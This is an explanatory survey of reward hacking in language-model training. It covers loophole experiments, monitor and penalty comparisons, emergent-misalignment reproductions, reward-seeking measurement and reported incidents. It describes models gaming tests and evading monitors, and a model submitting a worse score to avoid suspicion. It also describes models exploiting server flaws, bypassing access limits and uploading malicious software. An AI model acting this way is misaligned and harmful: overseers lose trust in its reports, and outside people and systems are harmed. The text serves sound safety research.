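In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its models went beyond the target they had permission to work on when given difficult or impossible tasks. The reported rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test covered unauthorised actions in general, so it does not give a rate for gaming unit tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

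METR had given a similar warning in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero cites a study by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which cheating generally rose with capability, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, stronger models cheated less.

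### Faulty tasks and other causes

*Steering RL Training* provides the clearest evidence that training itself can cause test gaming. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard programming problems. They rewarded it for passing the tests, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. They also left a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named that function but did not mention replacing it.

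Before training, the model gamed the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers passed only its own version of the tests. In another 14%, the model answered correctly but still replaced the tests, even though it gained nothing by doing so. Models trained without the loophole almost never gamed the tests.

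In ImpossibleBench, the requirements contradict each other, so it may be unclear which one an agent should follow. This experiment also avoids that ambiguity, because the tests for Qwen3-4B were correct and an honest solution would always pass. However, the model was small, and the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computation.

Faulty tasks make gaming more likely because they remove the reward for honest work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that Zhong and colleagues adapted, partly because many of its tasks were broken and might reject a correct solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* agrees with that criticism but also objects to the benchmark OpenAI recommended instead. Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, so they do not show how common such faults are in training tasks.

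A broken training task would still belong in the last row of the earlier table, where no honest attempt passes. If the agent never finds a shortcut, every attempt earns 0 and it learns nothing from the task. If it finds one, every reward it receives on that task reinforces cheating. Developers can remove some broken tasks by running a known correct solution through the tests, as Zhong and colleagues did for SWE-bench. This check won't reveal tests that accept the known solution but reject other correct ones.

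Rogero describes another training experiment, by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers told o3 what users wanted and what the grading program would reward, and made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

### What a human reviewer would catch

Anyone who can read code would reject the sorting program with three stored outputs. Many real exploits are almost as obvious. METR found in 2025 that o3 often described its strategy openly, and that the resulting programs usually failed in ways a user would soon notice.

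Recognising other cases requires time and knowledge of the task. In one ImpossibleBench task, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated settings, but a test required the old setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", meaning that older code would still work. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. A hurried person might well do the same, and the engineers in Wen and colleagues' study made similar mistakes.

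Zhong and colleagues' monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the bug-fixing tasks. The monitors also flagged some solutions to the unaltered tasks, and most of those that the researchers checked were real cheating.

Reading the finished code is not always enough. If an agent has copied a known solution from the internet, the code may still satisfy a reviewer who needs only a working program. But a developer who wants to train or measure problem-solving needs to see how the agent got the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule.

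### What happens when developers put checks back

*Steering RL Training* compared several ways of preventing a model from learning the loophole. Most used a monitor that examined each answer during training. Some runs subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for passing whenever the monitor flagged an answer. Others used screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the training update. Each version was run three times.

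The monitors were all automated and differed in quality. A perfect one compared each answer with the full set of true tests, and the researchers also made versions that were deliberately wrong 10% or 30% of the time. Another, called a probe, checked the model's internal activity for signs of gaming. The last was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
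|---|---|---|
| Perfect | gaming in about 0% of answers | 0.9% |
| Probe | 0%, and no run learned the loophole | one of three runs learned it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | gave protection, but coding suffered | two of three runs learned it, and coding suffered |

With the perfect monitor, the models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspect the ordinary training environment may have allowed some similar behaviour they had not noticed.

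Screening worked less well because it only dropped flagged answers from the update. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still counted, so replacing the tests continued to become more common. With a penalty, a flagged answer received no more reward than an ordinary wrong one but stayed in the update, so training made it less likely whenever other attempts at the same problem received more. Gaming hardly increased in the runs that combined a penalty with the perfect monitor.

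Penalties did more damage than screening when the monitor was wrong, because penalising a legitimate program discourages everything in it, including good code. At the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2 percentage points more coding performance.

Accuracy alone did not predict which monitors would prevent gaming. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and no run with a probe penalty learned the loophole. One of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor did learn it, which brought the average rate of gaming to 15%. Haiku caught 85% to 95% of the gaming but raised many false alarms, and it was right only about half the time. Most runs either avoided the loophole or learned it thoroughly, so three runs per version are too few for a firm ranking.

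A penalty can also be too small. If passing earns 1, the penalty is 1 and the monitor catches 90% of gaming, then gaming earns 0.1 on average. On a problem that honest attempts solve only 5% of the time, they earn an average of 0.05, which is still less than gaming. Raising the penalty to 2 would lower the average for gaming to −0.8, but it would also double the amount an honest answer loses to each false alarm.

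Some models may have learned to evade the monitor. In runs where the model learned the loophole, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, the answers became much longer, and Haiku was less accurate on long answers. In another, misleading code comments seemed to become more common. These runs were too few to show that evasion caused the decline.

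METR warned in 2025 that penalties might teach models to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. It suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, without penalising the model. According to Rogero, later work by Alibaba's Qwen team found that penalising particular patterns of gaming reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Rogero also cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning hid their intentions and kept cheating.

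The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable and removing that instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to learn to game the tests only when given the instruction. Some models seldom gamed the tests afterwards, while others did so almost as much as without the intervention. The prompt that prevented gaming best also reduced coding performance most. Anthropic has used the method for a different purpose, to stop gaming from spreading to other kinds of behaviour.

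### Would better tests be enough?

One objection is that badly made tests caused these problems, and that missing human feedback had little to do with them. *Steering RL Training* gives this objection some support. Once the researchers closed the loophole, the model learned to program without gaming the tests, and nobody had to read its code. Hiding the tests also removed almost all the cheating in ImpossibleBench.

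Better tests would fix the sorting example too. A test program could generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Stored outputs would then be useless, as long as the agent could not alter the checks. A sorting program that fails on one list in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, but only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000.

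Rare failures are much harder to find with random tests. If a program fails on one list in 100,000, it will pass 1,000 random tests 99% of the time. If it fails only on lists longer than any the test generator produces, running more of those tests will never reveal the fault.

Sorting is also unusually easy to specify. A bug report may say that a page loads slowly or that an error message is confusing, and whoever writes the tests has to decide what counts as a fix. Tests seldom check whether the next programmer will understand the code, or whether the agent changed something it should have left alone. Developers can add tests for such faults only after noticing them.

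Blocking one shortcut may also lead agents to look for another. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where agents could find existing solutions, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Someone had to read the records to discover this.

Developers therefore do not need a person to read every program, as the objection says. The people who build and repair the tests also provide human feedback, and one correction to a test can affect thousands of later attempts. But a test suite that nobody revises has the same weakness as a reward model that nobody updates, because the agent keeps searching for behaviour that its makers did not foresee.

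## Test gaming that spreads to other behaviour

An agent that learns to pass tests without doing the work may have learned only a trick that works on those tests. It may also have learned something broader, for instance that it can ignore instructions as long as the score is high. Developers can repair a faulty test once they find it, but a broad habit could appear in situations unrelated to testing. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

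### Anthropic's experiment and its reproduction

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model knowledge of three ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reward hacking could lead to the sabotage of research.

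Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters or the details of its training, so outsiders could not tell whether the result was general. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction with open models. It followed the original in three steps.

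1. The researchers told the models about the cheats in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them, and the later prompts did not mention them.
2. The models then trained with RL on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Passing the tests counted four times as much as correct formatting. A model could pass by making every comparison come out as equal, by ending the program before the tests ran, or by changing the test report to "passed".
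3. Once cheating had peaked, the researchers ran six evaluations adapted from Anthropic's. One tested whether the model would frame a colleague, and another whether it would disrupt monitoring.

The experiments used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. All four learned to cheat in the prompted version under most training settings, but only the Olmo models did in the document version. The table gives the rates of misconduct for the document runs in which the model learned to cheat and for three of the worst prompted runs.

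| Model | How it knew of the cheats | Average over six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
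| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

Test gaming did spread to other behaviour, but very unevenly. In the first row, framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The same model gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of direct questions about alignment, and in the other document runs the rate was between 1.5% and 7.5%.

The researchers also trained control models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. In the document version, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, because its control also became slightly more prone to misbehave. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in the prompted version. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, three of the models misbehaved more than before, but GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved significantly less.

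### Objections to the set-up

Both studies made sure that the models knew how to cheat. Anthropic used real training tasks in which the cheats already worked, whereas the reproduction built the loopholes into its tasks. Golechha and colleagues defend giving models this knowledge by arguing that text about reward hacking could easily get into ordinary training data, and may already have. In the document version, they also had to make the models try a wider range of answers before any learned to cheat. The experiments therefore show what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

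The documents themselves may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved more after training on them, before any RL, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in their model. Comparisons with the control models account for this effect because the controls were trained on the same documents, but comparisons with the original models do not.

In the prompted version, the instructions forbade the cheats, so each time a model earned reward by cheating, it was also rewarded for disobeying. This training might make a model generally disobedient even if cheating on tests has no wider effect of its own.

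Stricter marking may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Golechha and colleagues corrected Anthropic's evaluations, which sometimes counted gibberish, misunderstandings or academic discussion as misconduct, and rewrote marking rules that suited only Claude. They also used different models in their reproduction, and suggest that larger models might show a stronger effect.

With a larger KL penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but unexpectedly, it more often pretended in its written reasoning to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it wrote openly about cheating and misbehaved more in the other evaluations. The researchers suspect that the models that did not discuss the cheat had memorised it. The penalty could also explain the pretence, because the starting model would be much more likely to write about solving a problem than about faking a test report. Either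 way, someone reading the reasoning to look for cheating would have missed it in the runs with the larger penalty.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If rewarding disobedience causes the spread, developers could try permitting the cheats during training, so that using them isn't disobedient. Rewarding a cheat then no longer teaches the model to pursue reward against people's wishes. This technique is inoculation prompting, which the previous section described as a way to limit gaming itself.

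MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that asking the model to cheat reduced the spread of misconduct to other behaviour. A reproduction by Golechha and colleagues did not confirm this. One reader pointed out that in the reproduction, the prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the highest average rate of misconduct, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw any conclusion.

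Inoculation remains a plausible idea, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls it a partial remedy and cites later work in which models still generalised in undesirable ways. Inoculation also leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model continues to practise cheating.

### Aiming at the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for a more general lesson that a model might learn from RL. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. The CoinRun agents, for example, went right without forming a picture of a grader.

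Ordinary tests can't identify a reward-seeking model when the grader rewards what the developers want, because the model then behaves as they intended. So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

1. They wrote thousands of documents about an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The preferences concerned neutral matters, such as single or double quotation marks.
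2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the feature in question.

The documents have to state both the grader's preference and the users' preference. If a model learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. An early version of the method failed for this reason. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership wanted it too.

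The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other party opposes f) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party prefers f)

R is the share of outputs that have the feature f, and logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference. Logits make results comparable even when a feature starts out very common or very rare, because a rate near 0 or 100% can't go much further in that direction.

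To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of o3 from an RL run that focused on capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

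| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. It was therefore acting as if the grader rewarded completion, and in most cases it stopped once it believed otherwise.

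o3's coding preferences showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied. Its preferences between two parties other than the grader changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

Learning to cheat on tests also increased reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b, making it much more responsive to the grader's preferences in matters as harmless as code style. Reading about those preferences shifted the ordinary model's behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat.

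These results apply to coding tasks and to unreleased versions of o3. A model may think about graders during programming tasks like those in its training but behave differently in conversation. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues add that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured one party.

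### Why reward-seeking is hard to train away

The CoinRun agents improved when training included a few levels with the coin somewhere else. A reward-seeking model might not improve with examples like these. If it correctly guesses what the grader wants in them, it earns full reward, and training puts no pressure on it to change. The added examples may only teach it more about the grader's preferences.

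The model's behaviour is then least predictable when nobody is grading it or when the grader is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a model might try to take control of the process that sets its reward. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues and earlier work from 2024 by Denison and colleagues.

Newer models also show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report, from Anthropic's documents, that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the right answers submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would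 look suspicious if anyone checks".

Such models are harder to question directly. When researchers stated a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

### Which training pressures matter

Højmark and colleagues expect continued RL to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences gets high scores in many kinds of task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only there. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough.

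The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in initial frequency requires variety to grow by a constant factor. The argument fits the upward trend in o3, but it is untested there because Højmark and colleagues did not vary the range of tasks.

A trait can also become more common without helping the model at all. Suppose a model mentions the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Mentioning it makes no difference to success, but long reasoning does, with 60% of long attempts and 20% of short ones passing. If 80% of the attempts that mention the grader are long, compared with 30% of the others, they pass 52% of the time and the others 32%. Training that copies the passing attempts then raises the share that mention the grader to

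(0.10 × 0.52) / (0.10 × 0.52 + 0.90 × 0.32) = 15%

after a single round. Someone who saw only the rise might conclude that the model benefits from thinking about the grader. Penalising such mentions would remove them without affecting the pressure that made them common, which is the reward for long reasoning.

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures and explaining why a trait becomes more or less common during RL. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework and tested it on several models and training methods. They hope developers will be able to remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms.

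### Unintended actions on real websites

Outside such experiments, it is much harder to connect a model's conduct with its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted;
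- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects in the real world.

The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), most cases were what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task within its limits, it worked around them instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some failures, but noted that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

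Persistence looks like something RL on automated tests might teach. If stopping always earns a reward of 0 and a workaround sometimes earns 1, training favours the workaround. In ImpossibleBench, OpenAI's models cheated far less when they could hand the task to a person. But persistence could also have other causes, such as unclear instructions, and a list of incidents isn't enough to identify the cause.

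Anthropic had searched for a cause in training after more serious incidents. In an assessment published in September 2026, it examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

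Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete the task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

The company did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Adding more alignment training during RL made it rarer. Examples appeared in records of RL training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage it. This evidence is less relevant to recklessness, which is closer to persistence and more obviously connected with rewards for finishing a task.

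In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, which in this case was true, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

Mythos 5 also acted outside the scope of a test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it did so in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In this case, the institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were switched off. The test therefore shows what the model may do without other protections, but it is a poor guide to how often users would encounter this behaviour.

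### What models say and what they do

Models that take such actions often sound cooperative and apologise afterwards. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues that this is not a contradiction, because the part of a current model that talks to users and seems to want to obey them does not control the part that writes code or prose. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote the essay after an incident involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

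He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on reassurances from Berlin, probably believed them, and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. The Soviets would have been wrong to treat his friendliness as evidence of Germany's plans, even though he was not lying. On this view, users should take just as little comfort from a model's friendly tone, however sincere it seems.

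Some of Anthropic's findings fit this reading. When the researchers changed the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. METR's tests had found a similar gap in o3, which said every time that its plan to cheat was not what the user wanted.

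Other findings suggest a closer connection between words and actions. Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Another Claude model in the incidents, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In the promise experiment, o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing the grader's preference, so its reasoning matched its action, though neither matched its promise.

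Developers commonly train conversation on human preferences and coding on automated tests, so a single model could learn to be agreeable in one setting and to finish the task by any means in the other, without having a separate part for each. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders in work that resembles its reinforcement learning tasks. If this is right, people who judge only how a model talks are giving feedback on the setting where it already behaves well.

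Either explanation makes it risky to rely on a model's account of itself. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they accepted its claims about a simulation. The company had itself largely accepted such claims in July 2026, and later wrote that it should not have relied on them to make strong statements about what Claude believed.

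### Confining what cheating teaches

If cheating can change a model's other behaviour, developers have good reason to prevent it from having any lasting effect on the model. Penalties and screening, which the previous section compared, both depend on a monitor that recognises cheating.

Hu and colleagues propose a different use for an imperfect monitor in their October 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They did the work in MATS, a research training programme, with a co-author at Anthropic. Their method, GRAFT, adds a set of spare parameters to the model.

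1. The model attempts tasks and receives its usual reward, faulty or not.
2. A monitor flags the attempts that look like cheating.
3. Updates from the flagged attempts can change only the spare parameters.
4. After training, the developers delete the spare parameters.

With screening, the monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. A penalty would give undetected cheating a higher reward than detected cheating. But screening still lets the model learn from every cheat the monitor misses.

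Deleting the spare parameters can also remove cheats that the monitor never detected. This may be because the spare parameters learn to produce cheating in general, so the rest of the network learns less of it, even from attempts the monitor missed.

The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tested models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on tasks where penalties had taught models to cheat undetected. GRAFT reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models still improved at the intended tasks. In a larger test, Qwen3-32B was trained on records of more advanced models' work that included cheating, but did not learn to cheat. Hu and colleagues caution that the experiments used small models and simple monitors.

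## Training without people: self-grading and exact checkers

When developers remove people from training altogether, the result depends on what replaces them. Models that reward themselves for consistency usually improve for a while and then collapse. But a program that learned Go from the rules alone became stronger than the programs that had learned from human games.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

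A model can supply its own reward by majority vote. It attempts each problem several times, and every attempt that reaches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. It can also earn reward for confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a measure called self-certainty, which compares the model's prediction for each token with a distribution in which all tokens are equally likely. The reward is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 25% for each scores 0. A prediction of 70% for one token and 10% for each of the others scores 0.43, and a prediction of 97% for one and 1% for each of the others scores 2.08.

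Neither reward uses the right answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 7 four times, 12 three times and 5 once. The four attempts that gave 7 earn 1 and the other four earn 0. RL compares each attempt's reward with the average of 0.5, so it makes 7 more likely and the other answers less likely, even if the right answer is 12.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every update reached the exact solution to the RLHF formula, each one would multiply the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the example develops as follows.

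| Updates | Attempts that answer 7 (also the average reward) | Accuracy if 7 is right | Accuracy if 12 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 20% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 4% |

Real updates move the model in the same direction, but only part of the way. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, the model's top answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer.

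### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority voting over long training runs. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, taking the vote over 32 attempts per problem, and compared it each time with training on the true answers.

At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on new competition problems. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on true answers. With the third and hardest set, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the level reached with true answers. It later collapsed, just as the vote reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1 and a few incoherent words.

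A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward encourages agreement whether or not the answer is right, and that giving the same answer to every question may be easier to learn than mathematics.

Rewarding a model for confidence fails in different ways depending on how confidence is measured. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of an output made outputs very short, because each additional token can only lower it. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but even under the most stable settings, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

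*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reported that using a model's self-certainty as the reward matched training on true answers in mathematics. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting when prolonged, and that majority voting worked only for models specialised in mathematics. The length of training probably explains much of the disagreement.

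### Why wrong votes can help at first

The eight-answer example cannot explain the early gains, because a vote on a single problem only reinforces what the model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the gains to training on many problems at once. Each update sums the changes from a whole batch and applies them to the same parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own attempts account for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it.

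In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The right votes pushed the parameters in a common direction, roughly towards better mathematics, while the wrong votes pushed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled each other out.

Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, ruined it. Voting should therefore fail where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many problems. In their runs, training on true answers still worked better than voting.

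Shared parameters also help explain the collapse. He and colleagues found that training remained stable on 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking on 512 or more, even though more data usually makes training safer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, such as a general preference for the answer 1. As the number of problems grows, each receives a smaller share of the training, so the problem-specific preferences strengthen more slowly. Every problem reinforces the shared preference, so adding problems doesn't slow its growth. With enough problems, the shared preference dominates before the individual answers have settled.

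In simulations with two possible answers and three attempts per problem, the takeover happened when

λ² · N · G > 2.6, approximately

where N is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each one, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. With λ at 0.1, collapse then begins at about 500 problems, and with λ at 0.2, at about 130. These values of λ are only illustrative, and nobody can read λ off a large language model. But when Ding removed the shared direction from a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when the direction was restored.

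### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak by setting aside 1% of the problems and checking the model's answers to them against the true answers, which brings back a little outside feedback. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for as long as they continued training. They could identify those problems without true answers, by how often the model gave the same answer on repeated attempts.

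Another remedy was to take the vote once, with the original model, and keep those answers as fixed labels. Accuracy was about as good as with repeated votes, and training was much more stable. Freezing a reward model did harm in the experiments described earlier, because the policy found outputs that the reward model misjudged. A fixed list of answers leaves less room for this, since a policy that always answers 1 gets no reward on a problem whose label is 12.

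Later methods try to obtain a second opinion or to notice trouble sooner:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the vote on a reworded version of the question, or from a separate copy of the model that changes slowly.
- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the stage at which right answers vanish from the model's attempts. After that, no vote can bring them back.
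- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between attempts and uses them selectively.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worst-case run in which the problems were so hard for the model that its majority votes were almost always wrong from the start. Agreement among its answers rose to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

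### When random rewards also work

Some of the early gains may have had little to do with voting. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the main model Shafayat and colleagues had used, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
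|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with 50% odds for every attempt | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by less than 6 points. In other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the meaningless rewards usually didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

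Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm's limit on how much one update can change a probability. This limit can favour whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

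That habit explains only part of the gain. If both success rates had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added fewer than 12. The other 10 points or so must have another cause.

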